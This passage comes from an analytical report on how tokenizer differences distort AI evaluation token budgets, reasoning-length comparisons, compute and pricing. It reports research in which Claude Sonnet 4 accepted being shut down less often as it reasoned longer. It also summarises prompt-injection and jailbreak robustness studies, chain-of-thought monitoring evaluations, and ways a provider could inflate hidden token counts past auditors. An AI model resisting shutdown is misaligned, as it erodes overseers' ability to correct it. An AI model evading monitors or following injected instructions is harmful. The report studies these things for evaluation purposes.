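| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |

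These are averages over six models, and the gains varied widely. The figure for FrontierMath is 11.7 plus or minus 11. The slope also depends on the size of the token cap. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. If that means percentage points, each doubling of the budget added 7.5 points, and an *r* of 1.35 would lower the score by 3.3 points. That is far more than the loss shown in the table for the same benchmarks at larger budgets.

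On the corporate network range, a tenfold budget adds 5.8 steps, or 1.7 per doubling, if the 59% gain applies to the 9.8 steps of Opus 4.6. At that rate, an *r* of 1.35 reduces progress by about 0.75 steps. The improvement from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 was 8.1 steps, so the tokenizer can account for only a small part of it. It could, however, account for all of a half-step gap between two models.

### How many turns the tokenizer costs

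An agent that rereads its history uses more tokens on each turn than on the one before. If every turn adds *s* tokens to the conversation, *n* turns use

*s* (1 + 2 + … + *n*) ≈ *s n*² / 2

so a budget of *B* tokens allows about √(2*B*/*s*) turns. A less economical tokenizer replaces *s* with *rs*, and the number of turns falls by a factor of √*r*. For *r* = 1.35 that is a loss of 14%.

An agent that rereads all its earlier text every turn gets 70 turns from a budget of 2.5 million tokens if each turn adds 1,000 new tokens. If the same text takes 1,350 tokens per turn, it gets 60. In the first case, only 70,000 tokens are new text, and the other 97% of the budget is used for rereading. The loss of turns and the loss of 0.43 of a doubling are two measures of the same handicap, so they shouldn't be added together.

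The loss is larger when rereading history takes up less of the budget. If an agent keeps no history, or if a long system prompt makes up most of what it reads on each turn, every turn uses nearly the same number of tokens. The number of turns then falls by a factor of *r*, so *r* = 1.35 means 26% fewer turns.

Compaction changes the result. Suppose a short summary replaces the history each time it reaches *K* tokens. The history then grows repeatedly from almost nothing to *K*, so an average turn uses about *K*/2 tokens and the budget allows about 2*B*/*K* turns, regardless of *s* and *r*. With a budget of 50 million tokens and compaction at 130,000, both agents in the example get about 760 turns.

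The agent whose tokenizer uses more tokens for the same text loses memory instead. It reaches 130,000 tokens after 96 turns, while the other agent takes 130 turns, so it has to compress its history seven times during the run rather than five. Each summary may leave out a password or a failed attempt that the agent needs to remember. The size of this effect is unknown because it depends on how good the summaries are.

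SWE-Bench Pro provides a rough check on the formula. At 16 million tokens for 250 turns, the average turn used 64,000 tokens, close to half of 130,000.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

A token cap affects the longest tasks most. For 211 software tasks from the research organisation METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled human needs with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve the task. The two followed a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Because the comparison used only the most token-efficient successful run for each task, it suggests that long tasks need more tokens because they involve more work, and not just because agents waste more.

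If the tokens needed grow as human time to the power *p*, the longest task that fits within a fixed budget shrinks by a factor of *r*^(1/*p*). For *r* = 1.35, this is a reduction of 26% when *p* is 1.0 and 35% when *p* is 0.7. AISI's examples suggest a steeper relation. They give thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, whereas an exponent of 1.0 would give only 60 times as many tokens for an hour as for a minute. The examples may be rough, or the exponent may describe time as a function of tokens, in which case the reduction is 19% to 26%.

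The data come from 31 sets of model results, and the models don't all use the same tokenizer, but this hardly affects the exponent. Even if every one-minute task were counted with one tokenizer and every ten-hour task with another that produced 35% more tokens, the exponent would change by only about 0.05.

The effect on a measured time horizon is somewhat smaller than the effect on the longest task that fits in the budget, because models also fail for reasons that more tokens wouldn't fix. Raising AISI's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (4.3 doublings) multiplied the horizon by seven. An *r* of 1.35 is a tenth of that increase on a logarithmic scale, so it changes the horizon by a factor of 7^0.1, or about 1.21. A model with a 2-hour horizon would appear to have one of 1 hour 39 minutes. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the difference is equivalent to 1.3 months of progress.

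The next table shows the same calculations for other values of *r*. The highest value is the ratio between the newest Claude tokenizer's token count and GPT's on Playcode's TypeScript file. The success column uses the slope from AISI's cyber example.

| *r* | Share of a doubling | Turns lost, rereading everything | Success lost (points) | Time horizon lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.14 | 5% | 0.7 | 6% |
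| 1.35 | 0.43 | 14% | 2.3 | 18% |
| 1.73 | 0.79 | 24% | 4.3 | 30% |

### When the error matters

The tokenizer can lower an agent's success rate by at most the share of runs that use up the token budget, because a slightly larger budget wouldn't have helped a run that stopped for another reason. When McFadyen and colleagues told agents whether their answers were correct, only 0.3% of SWE-Bench Pro runs and 0.5% of HealthBench runs used up the budget. On TerminalBench, 13.2% did, so a tokenizer that encodes the same text in fewer tokens could in principle raise success there by up to 13 points, though the slope suggests a much smaller gain. Most other unsuccessful runs ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer.

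AISI's time horizon results include an example of each case. According to AISI, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, so its tokenizer did not hurt its results on them. GPT-5.5 solved only five of the six on every attempt, but it solved the sixth on every attempt too once AISI removed the cap. The budget determined the result on that task, and a different tokenizer could have changed it too.

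A single all-or-nothing task is especially sensitive to tokenizer differences. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If *r* = 1.35, a run that takes 30 million tokens with one tokenizer takes 40.5 million with the other. With a cap of 35 million, the first agent would complete the attack and the second would run out of tokens and fail, even if both did the same things.

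It also matters which model the tokenizer difference favours. In AISI's later tests, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's tokenizer uses more tokens for the same text, so the token cap can't explain its lead. Ten attempts each is a small sample, but correcting for the tokenizer would only strengthen the result.

The opposite case is more worrying for safety. If a model whose tokenizer needs more tokens for the same text scores just below a danger threshold, the cap may have kept it from showing a capability that an attacker could reach with a slightly larger token budget.

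### CAISI's weighted tokens

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, doesn't count all tokens equally. It introduced weighted tokens in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the definition as

*W* = *O* + 0.23 *U* + 0.02 *I*

where *O* is the number of output tokens, *U* the number of unique input tokens and *I* the total number of input tokens. An agent that rereads a 100,000-token history pays for only 2,000 weighted tokens. The budget is 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench, where agents translate programs between programming languages, and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles. On SWE-Bench Verified, another set of software repair tasks, it is 500,000.

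In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI wrote that it controlled weighted budgets and agent design "to ensure comparability". The weights make budgets fairer between an agent that takes many short turns and one that takes a few long ones, but they don't correct for tokenizers. All three terms of *W* are counts of the model's own tokens, so a tokenizer that produces *r* times as many tokens for every kind of text makes *W* *r* times as large.

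The weights change how many turns an agent loses. Suppose each turn adds 300 tokens of output and 700 tokens of unique input, meaning text the agent reads for the first time. A budget of 1 million weighted tokens allows about 294 turns. At *r* = 1.35, the same budget allows about 250, a loss of 15%, which is slightly more than with unweighted tokens. Because output is weighted much more heavily than input, the value of *r* for the model's own writing matters more than the value for the files it reads.

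This could matter in the GLM-5.2 assessment, where GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on CTF-Archive-Diamond and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%. With the slope from AISI's cyber example, an *r* of 1.4 to 1.73 between their tokenizers would lower Mythos Preview's score by 2.6 to 4.3 points, which is most of the 4.9-point gap. That slope may not apply to CAISI's tasks, and the gap is only 1.3 times its standard error, so the two scores don't establish which model is better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.4%, and the tokenizer can't plausibly explain its 22-point gap with GPT-5.5.

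On ExploitBench, another cyber benchmark, CAISI limited agents to 300 messages instead of setting a token budget. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. If token budgets held Mythos Preview back, that would explain the reversal, because a message limit doesn't depend on the tokenizer. But a simpler explanation for such a large change is that the two benchmarks test different skills.

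Tokenizer differences are less likely to undermine CAISI's broader conclusions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that the best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, and removing a handicap of a few points wouldn't close that gap.

### METR's limits

METR, which estimates time horizons for software tasks, handles budgets differently. It runs each model six times on every task, with a limit on tokens and time, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this process but doesn't state the current limits.

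In a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR gave two versions of DeepSeek-R1 a budget of 8 million tokens per run and the other models 2 million. Among the models with the smaller budget, METR expected that only Qwen2.5-72B would have benefited substantially from more tokens, but an unreliable connection to that model had prevented longer runs.

METR aimed for sufficient budgets rather than equal ones, and gave some models four times as many tokens as others. If every budget is large enough that more tokens wouldn't help, differences between tokenizers hardly matter. But a flat success rate doesn't prove that a budget is large enough, because the rate can rise again when the agent gets enough tokens for a harder group of tasks.

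### The case for token caps

Token caps are easy to set, and another laboratory can repeat a test with the same cap. With a time limit, how much an agent can do depends on how busy the provider's computers are. Caps also keep costs down. AISI paid about $10 for an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive run. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model.

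AISI's argument that a fixed cap makes results comparable over time holds as long as the tokenizer stays the same. After Anthropic changed its tokenizer in 2026, 2.5 million tokens held about as much text as 1.9 million had before. A tester who kept the cap unchanged would have unintentionally given the newer Claude models a smaller budget.

Caps are also harmless where performance has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues found that all six models stopped improving on HealthBench within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. But all ten models were still improving on AISI's hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, so the tokenizer still matters for the tests most relevant to dangerous capabilities.

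Testers can keep the cap and correct for much of the error afterwards. If they run every agent to a large limit and record how many tokens it had used when it succeeded, they can calculate its success rate at any smaller budget. If *r* is 1.4 between two models on the text of the runs, testers can compare the first model at 10 million tokens with the second at 14 million without running anything again. This doesn't undo the effects of compaction, which happened at the same token count for both agents. To remove those effects too, testers would have to set a separate compaction threshold for each tokenizer before starting the runs.

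## Can reasoning budgets and reasoning lengths be compared between models?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and these can take many more tokens than the answer. Evaluators often limit these reasoning tokens separately from an agent's total budget, and safety researchers plot results against them. If the tokenizer ratio *r* is roughly constant, trends within one model still hold, but ranking two models at equal reasoning length is less reliable. Outsiders often can't correct the ranking because the developer keeps the reasoning secret.

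### Caps, targets and effort levels

The strictest control is a hard cap. Anthropic's max_tokens setting limits a request's total output, including reasoning, and according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude never generates past it. A model still reasoning when it reaches the cap stops without answering. At *r* = 1.35, a model whose tokenizer uses more tokens for the same text has written 26% less than the other model when it reaches the cap. In a test of harmful requests, software that treats an empty reply as a refusal would record the cut-off as safe behaviour.

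Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a reasoning budget as a target that the model may stop well short of. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic called it the maximum number of tokens the model may use.

With an effort level, the user picks a word such as "low" or "high" instead of a number, and the model judges how much reasoning each request needs. Claude 4.7 and later models accept only effort levels, not token budgets. Changing the tokenizer can cut reasoning short under a token cap, but not at a given effort level. Developers don't share a scale for effort, however. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a documentation page for its testing software Inspect, lists what the software sends to each model when a tester asks for "xhigh" effort.

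| Model | What Inspect sends for "xhigh" |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 to 4.5 | a budget of 32,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | high |
| Claude 4.7 and later | xhigh |
| OpenAI's GPT models | xhigh |
| Gemini 3 and later | high |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | max |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | high, its only level apart from "none" |

Even the same effort label can produce different behaviour. GPT-5.6 models may skip reasoning on an easy question at any effort level. If the tester doesn't set an effort level, GPT-5.5 defaults to medium and Claude Opus 5 to high. For models that need a token budget, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, converts "high" into 80% of the output cap, so "high" gives a larger budget when the cap is larger.

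### What 16,000 reasoning tokens hold

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues gave every model 16,000 reasoning tokens per call and set effort to "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's. They chose 16,000 because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks at that budget.

On Playcode's TypeScript file, the older Claude tokenizer averages 3.22 characters per token and GPT's averages 4.24. At those rates, 16,000 tokens hold about 51,500 characters for Claude and 67,800 for GPT, and Claude would need about 21,100 tokens to match GPT's 67,800 characters. On English prose the gap is only about 5%. If accuracy peaks at a certain amount of text, the best token budget differs between the two families, and the size of the difference depends on what the models write.

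The kind of text affects the number of characters per token about as much as the choice between these two tokenizers does. *LoPace* (2026) used one older OpenAI tokenizer and measured 2.8 to 3.5 characters per token on prompts that were mostly code. At those rates, 16,000 tokens hold 44,800 to 56,000 characters.

The shared limit may not have worked the same way for both model families. Inspect, which McFadyen and colleagues used, offers explicit token budgets for older Claude models but only effort levels for OpenAI's. The limit also applies to each call separately, so an agent that runs out of reasoning tokens on one call can continue on the next. The tokenizer therefore probably has little effect on the agent's final score, though it would matter more in a test that allows only one call.

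### Tasks where longer reasoning does harm

Longer reasoning usually helps, but Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which it lowers accuracy. They varied reasoning length in two main ways. First, they gave Claude and open-weight models a number of tokens to use, with phrases ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", and set OpenAI's models to low, medium or high effort. Requested length correlated only modestly with actual length, so they plotted accuracy against the tokens each model used. Second, they let the model choose its own length, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

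Ranking removes nearly all of the tokenizer's influence. If another tokenizer counted 30% more tokens in all five answers, their order would stay the same.

One task begins with a sentence like "You have an apple and an orange", adds irrelevant mathematical statements and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

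A model that starts badly may keep writing, so a long answer may be a symptom of confusion as well as a cause of it. Tests in which Gema and colleagues set the length help to separate the two explanations. Opus 4 also got worse at longer requested lengths, which suggests that length itself does harm. R1's steep fall did not appear in these tests, so confusion may explain much of that fall.

OpenAI's o3 was steadier on this task. Gema and colleagues note that this may be partly because it wrote less reasoning than the other two models. The tokenizer matters for this comparison, because Opus 4 and o3 could write the same amount of text and still differ in reasoning tokens by 5% on prose or 32% on code.

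The same group also tested safety-relevant behaviour with multiple-choice questions. One set includes a question about how the model feels about developers unplugging it in favour of a better assistant. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76% and R1's stayed between 71% and 72%. Both the fall and the rise would still appear if reasoning length were counted with a different tokenizer.

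The ranking at the longest settings also holds, with o3 leading Sonnet 4 by 29 points. Even if Sonnet's entire 13-point fall took place within one doubling of length, an *r* of 1.32 would shift its result by only about 5 points. The meaning of Sonnet's answers is less certain because it often questioned whether its preference for survival was real or simulated. Most of the other safety tasks showed flat or noisy trends.

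Gema and colleagues also checked that their token limits left room for a solution. For logic puzzles on grids of up to 8 by 8 cells, they allowed 100 tokens (about 80 words) for each of 64 deductions, or 6,400 tokens in total, well within the limit of 16,000. At Anthropic's rate of 0.555 words per token for Opus 4.7, the same deductions would take about 9,200 tokens, which is still within the limit.

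Accuracy stayed high with long reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, so the harm depends on the task. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) finds that more reasoning also doesn't reliably help on questions that depend on knowing facts.

### Reasoning length and resistance to attack

OpenAI researchers had reported a more encouraging trend earlier that year. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much the models reasoned. They did not train either model to resist the attacks. In some tests, the attacker tried to make the model answer "42" to an arithmetic problem. In others, a web page contained hidden instructions to output a particular word.

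For attacks with a clear definition of success, the success rate usually approached zero as the model reasoned more. It sometimes rose first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five effort levels, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between took 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9 attempts, so resistance to attack didn't rise steadily with effort. When the testers' successful prompts were tried at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest. The tokenizer can't affect these figures because they depend on requested effort, not on a token count.

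More reasoning did little to protect against requests whose harmfulness was open to interpretation. An automated attacker that could rephrase each request up to 25 times succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grading program and the model's own rules, since a reworded request may no longer break those rules. That is plausible, but real misuse often involves information with both harmless and harmful uses, so results on the clear-cut tasks probably overstate how much protection more reasoning provides.

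The downward trend holds when the tokenizer changes, but the number of tokens at which an attack stops working depends on the tokenizer. If attacks on one model fail after 2,000 reasoning tokens, the same text is 2,640 tokens at *r* = 1.32, so another model with a threshold of 2,640 in its own tokens might be no easier to attack. The two OpenAI models both came out between GPT-4o and GPT-5, so they probably share a tokenizer, and their reasoning lengths would then be directly comparable.

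Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Phi-reasoning also resist attacks better when forced to reason for longer. The trend reverses if the attacker can see the reasoning, perhaps because a longer text has more places for harmful content to appear. Both trends can be interpreted within a single model, but each family has its own tokenizer, so ranking models at one fixed token length would mix differences in robustness with differences in how much text fits in each token.

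*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust. Two models' curves can therefore have different slopes, and their ranking may depend on the reasoning length at which they are compared. Even a small *r* can reverse the ranking where the curves cross, but not where they are far apart.

### Reasoning length and monitoring

Developers also want to check a model's reasoning for signs of deception or cheating, and they can use a second model, called a monitor, to do this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of how well this works, with 24 test environments in all. Some introduce a change, such as a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. Others test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took on a problem with few possible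 solutions, or predict something measurable, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than looking only at actions and answers. One exception was a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where the monitor did very poorly.

OpenAI compared its own models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. At equal token counts, such a comparison can favour the model whose tokenizer fits more text into each token, because the monitor has more text to read. Suppose two models' reasoning is equally revealing per thousand characters, but one model uses 1.32 times as many tokens for the same text (*r* = 1.32). That model gives the monitor 24% less text for the same number of tokens, so it looks harder to monitor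 on a graph of results against reasoning tokens.

Another of OpenAI's experiments largely avoids this problem. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining computation varied a hundredfold, then compared them at equal scores on mathematics, science and programming tests, regardless of how long they reasoned. A smaller model at high reasoning effort could nearly match a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model requires more computation and sacrifices a little capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model size only once and the medium-sized model did not follow the trend.

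### A token count without the text

Outsiders never see the full reasoning text of most leading commercial models, so they can't measure it in what Schaeffer and Koyejo call a unit that belongs to the text. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of Claude's reasoning, which the user can send back but not read, with or without a summary. According to *Token Inflation* (2026), OpenAI's o1 and o3 return only a short summary, though the user pays for the full reasoning.

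The user gets a count of the reasoning tokens. An example response in Anthropic's documentation reports 348 output tokens, 312 of them for reasoning. Running another tokenizer on the visible summary would count the tokens in the summary, not the 312 reasoning tokens.

Secrecy about models' reasoning already limits safety research. Gema and colleagues found that o3-mini did worse with longer reasoning on questions about preferring immediate rewards, but couldn't examine the reasoning to find out why. OpenAI's comparison of monitorability included other developers' models only if their full reasoning was available.

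When the reasoning text is unavailable, an average value of *r* measured on prose is a poor way to convert the token count, because reasoning may mix sentences with equations, program code and strings of digits. If the older Claude tokenizer counts 10,000 reasoning tokens, GPT's would count about 9,500 if the text is prose and 7,600 if it is code. If the newer Claude tokenizer counts 10,000, GPT's would count about 7,100 for prose and 5,800 for code. An unknown mixture could fall anywhere between the prose and code figures, and one full of digits could fall outside them.

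The mixture of text can also change as reasoning gets longer. A model might answer briefly in prose but write pages of calculations when told to think hard. Converting the token counts would then slightly change the shape of the trend, even within one model.

Roberts and colleagues found that token counts differ between tokenizers more in some languages than in others, so the language of the reasoning adds more uncertainty. If a model switches from English to a language with a token premium of 2, the same reasoning will appear twice as long on a graph.

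Hidden reasoning also makes it hard to compare successive models from one developer. Opus 4.7 has a new tokenizer and produces more reasoning at higher effort levels. If a tester sees 40% more reasoning tokens than with Opus 4.6, the reasoning text could be 4% to 40% longer, given Anthropic's stated range for the tokenizer.

### Can outsiders check the count?

Outsiders also have to trust that the count is right. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a provider could inflate it, either by reporting more tokens than the model produced or by padding the reasoning with worthless text. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) cites an evaluation of o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. More than 60% of the cost was for hidden reasoning, so overstating the reasoning tokens by 30% could add more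 than $12,000 to the bill.

The same work proposes a program that estimates reasoning length from the question and answer alone. *CoIn* (2025) instead has a trusted third party check both the number of hidden tokens and whether their content makes sense. *CoIn* detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts.

*Token Inflation* later showed that a dishonest provider could defeat *CoIn* by reusing or inventing plausible blocks of reasoning. This raised the reported token count by an average of 1,469%, to almost 16 times the true count, without detection. Another auditing method missed a net inflation of about 51% even when the auditor could read all the reasoning. The text alone doesn't determine the token count, because one vocabulary can split the same string in several ways.

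These attacks show what a provider could do, but they aren't evidence that any provider does it. The possible error is still far larger than any difference between tokenizers, so a safety result that relies on a provider's token count requires some trust in the provider. Even an accurate token count wouldn't give the length of the text. Providers could include the number of characters in the reasoning with each response, which would reveal little about the reasoning and let outsiders calculate its compression ratio.

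## How does the tokenizer enter the cost and compute of training and testing a model?

Evaluators also use token counts as a proxy for computation and money, and extra tokens do add to both. People make mistakes when they treat equal token counts as equal computation, or compare prices per token as if every token represented the same amount of text.

### What it takes to process a token

A model performs one multiplication and one addition per token with each parameter it uses. With *N* active parameters, a token therefore costs about 2*N* FLOP. Attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it, costs extra. *CWM* (2025), which describes an open-weight model for writing code, works out the cost of attention during training. Running a trained model takes a third of that, which gives

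FLOP per token ≈ 2*N* + 2*SdL*

where *S* is the length of the text in tokens, *d* the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it) and *L* the number of layers.

If a tokenizer produces *r* times as many tokens for a text, the total computation from the first term is *r* times as large. The total from the attention term is *r*² times as large, because there are *r* times as many tokens and the model relates each one to *r* times as many others. The table shows the combined effect of *r* = 1.35 for a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192.

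| Length of text in the first tokenizer's tokens | Attention's share of computation | Computation with the second tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.35 times |
| 10,000 | 9% | 1.39 times |
| 100,000 | 48% | 1.58 times |
| 1 million | 90% | 1.78 times |

A design with cheaper attention would bring the lower rows closer to 1.35, but not below it.

Memory also limits how fast a model runs. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how fast the world's newest Nvidia chips could run the open model Kimi K2.6. It divides each request into two stages. The chips first process the input all at once, at a speed limited mainly by computation. They then produce the output one token at a time, and for each token they must fetch the parameters and a stored record of the conversation from memory. That record grows with the number of tokens, so a tokenizer that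 splits the same text into more tokens slows the second stage too.

Epoch AI estimates that the chips could produce 6 billion output tokens per second if each request had 25,000 input tokens, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. Making the input about five times as long therefore cuts output to a twelfth. If the decline between those two points is smooth, a request with 35% more input tokens would take nearly 60% more chip time.

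The stored record also means that an agent's token budget doesn't measure its computation. The budget counts old text again on every turn, but a provider that keeps the record doesn't have to process that text again. In the earlier example of a budget of 2.5 million tokens, one agent got 70 turns and processed 70,000 new tokens. The agent with *r* = 1.35 got 60 turns of 1,350 tokens, or 81,000 new tokens. On the same budget, the second agent therefore performs 16% more computation than the first, leaving attention aside, and handles 14% less text.

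### Equal tokens in models of different sizes

Model size often matters more than the tokenizer. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, as Epoch AI explains. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope gave the example of DeepSeek V3, which has about 37 billion active parameters out of 700 billion. It needs about 74 billion FLOP per token before attention, compared with 140 billion for a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters.

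With a budget of 10 million tokens each, the second model does 1.9 times as much computation. Even if DeepSeek's tokenizer produced 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text, DeepSeek would still do almost 30% less computation than the second model. Most leading commercial developers don't publish their models' active parameter counts, so outsiders can't convert those models' token budgets into FLOP.

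Longer tokens can also offset the extra compute a larger model needs per byte of text. Limisiewicz and colleagues compared a 3.3-billion-parameter model averaging 4 bytes per token with a 6.7-billion-parameter model averaging 8. Both used about 2.1 billion FLOP per byte, since the larger model processed half as many tokens for the same text. With equal training compute, the smaller model scored 70.6% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, and the larger one scored 68.6%. If both had trained on the same number of tokens, the larger model would have used about twice as much compute and trained on twice as much text.

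### Price per token and price per text

Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A million characters of input cost $1.47 on Opus 4.6 and $2.00 on Opus 4.7, or 36% more, based on Anthropic's estimates of how much text a token holds. Differences in *r* can also make the model with the lower price per token cost more for the same text. If one model costs $4 per million tokens and another costs $5, but the first uses 1.35 times as many tokens, text that costs $5 on the second model costs $5.40 on the first.

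Some providers also charge more per token once a request passes a certain number of tokens. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-5.6 models and raises the output price by half for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. At the number of characters per token Playcode measured for TypeScript, that is about 1.15 million characters. With the newer Claude tokenizer, the same threshold would fall at about 670,000 characters, though Anthropic's prices don't change with length.

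Actual bills depend on more than the tokenizer. Summerville analysed over a million OpenRouter requests from customers whose most-used model changed from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. OpenRouter records both the provider's token count and its own, which counts every four ordinary characters as one token. OpenRouter's count stays the same when a provider changes its tokenizer, so it gives a common unit for prompts, answers and costs. The token increase in the table is the increase in the provider's count relative to OpenRouter's.

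| Prompt length (OpenRouter tokens) | Token increase | Change in answer length | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 45% | −62% | −1.6% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | 42% | +4% | +27% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 34% | +30% | +25% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | 32% | +13% | +21% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | 32% | +19% | +12% |
| Over 128,000 | 33% | +26% | +15% |

Short prompts became slightly cheaper because Opus 4.7 gave much shorter answers to them, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. For longer prompts, Summerville credits caching. When a request repeats earlier input, the provider can reuse its stored work and charge 90% less for that part. For the longest prompts, 93% of the additional tokens were cached.

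The discount on cached tokens can't fully explain the smaller increase in cost, however. If a tokenizer produces 33% more tokens of every kind, the bill rises by 33% whatever the discount. The bill can rise by less only if something else changes, such as the share of input that is cached. Summerville's averages for the longest prompts suggest that it would be enough for that share to rise from about 89% to 92%. Customers may have run longer agent sessions after switching, which would reuse more text.

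The 12% to 27% figure is therefore the change in what these customers paid for their own mix of work. An evaluator who reruns a fixed test with the same caching and the same answers should expect costs to rise by the full tokenizer ratio. OpenRouter sells access to models, so it has an interest in showing that the increase is modest.

Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. At that pace, an *r* of 1.35 cancels about three months of price cuts, so a cost comparison needs to include the date of the prices as well as the tokenizer.

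### Cost per solved task

The cost of completing a task is often a more useful measure than the cost of processing a text. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI compared the model's average cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini on the tasks both solved, using the developers' listed prices.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Input, not cached | $1.74 | $0.75 |
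| Input, cached | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek costs more for new input and less for everything else, so the price list alone doesn't show which model is cheaper. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. That is an improvement on 2025, when NIST reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US models on cost.

This method needs no correction for the tokenizer, because the bill already includes any extra tokens. But the tokenizer could have affected which US model CAISI chose for the comparison. CAISI excluded US models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The price filter would remove a model with a high price per token even if that model is cheap per task because its tokenizer produces fewer tokens or it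 works efficiently.

Counting only tasks that both models solve also leaves out the cost of failures. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 used more tokens on tasks that every model failed than on tasks that every model solved, but the difference was less than 0.5 million. For Kimi-K2 it was about 2 million. A buyer who can't tell in advance which tasks will fail has to pay for the failed tasks too.

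On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the gap remained on the 230 tasks that all the models solved. Each model's count comes from its own tokenizer. On code, the older Claude tokenizer produces 1.32 times as many tokens as GPT's. For that difference alone to cause a gap of 1.5 million, Claude would have to average about 6 million tokens per task, which is close to the count for the problems that used the most tokens. The tokenizer can therefore explain only part of the gap. GPT-5 also opened and edited files less often, and those counts don't depend on how text is tokenized.

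Token use also varies widely between runs. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of a model's four runs on a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. This variation can easily hide an *r* of 1.35 in a single run. Averaging over hundreds of runs removes most of the random variation but not the tokenizer's effect, so a precise average can still be misleading.

### One answer, two bills

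The same text can have different prices even with one model and one tokenizer, because the model can generate it with different numbers of tokens. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues asked models to translate, spell-check or rephrase short Wikipedia texts. They sent each prompt 100 times, changing only the random seed, and compared the token counts of identical answers. Qwen2.5-7B produced the same German translation of a sentence about a Brazilian river once in 26 tokens and once in 28. At a fixed price per token, the 28-token version costs 7.7% more.

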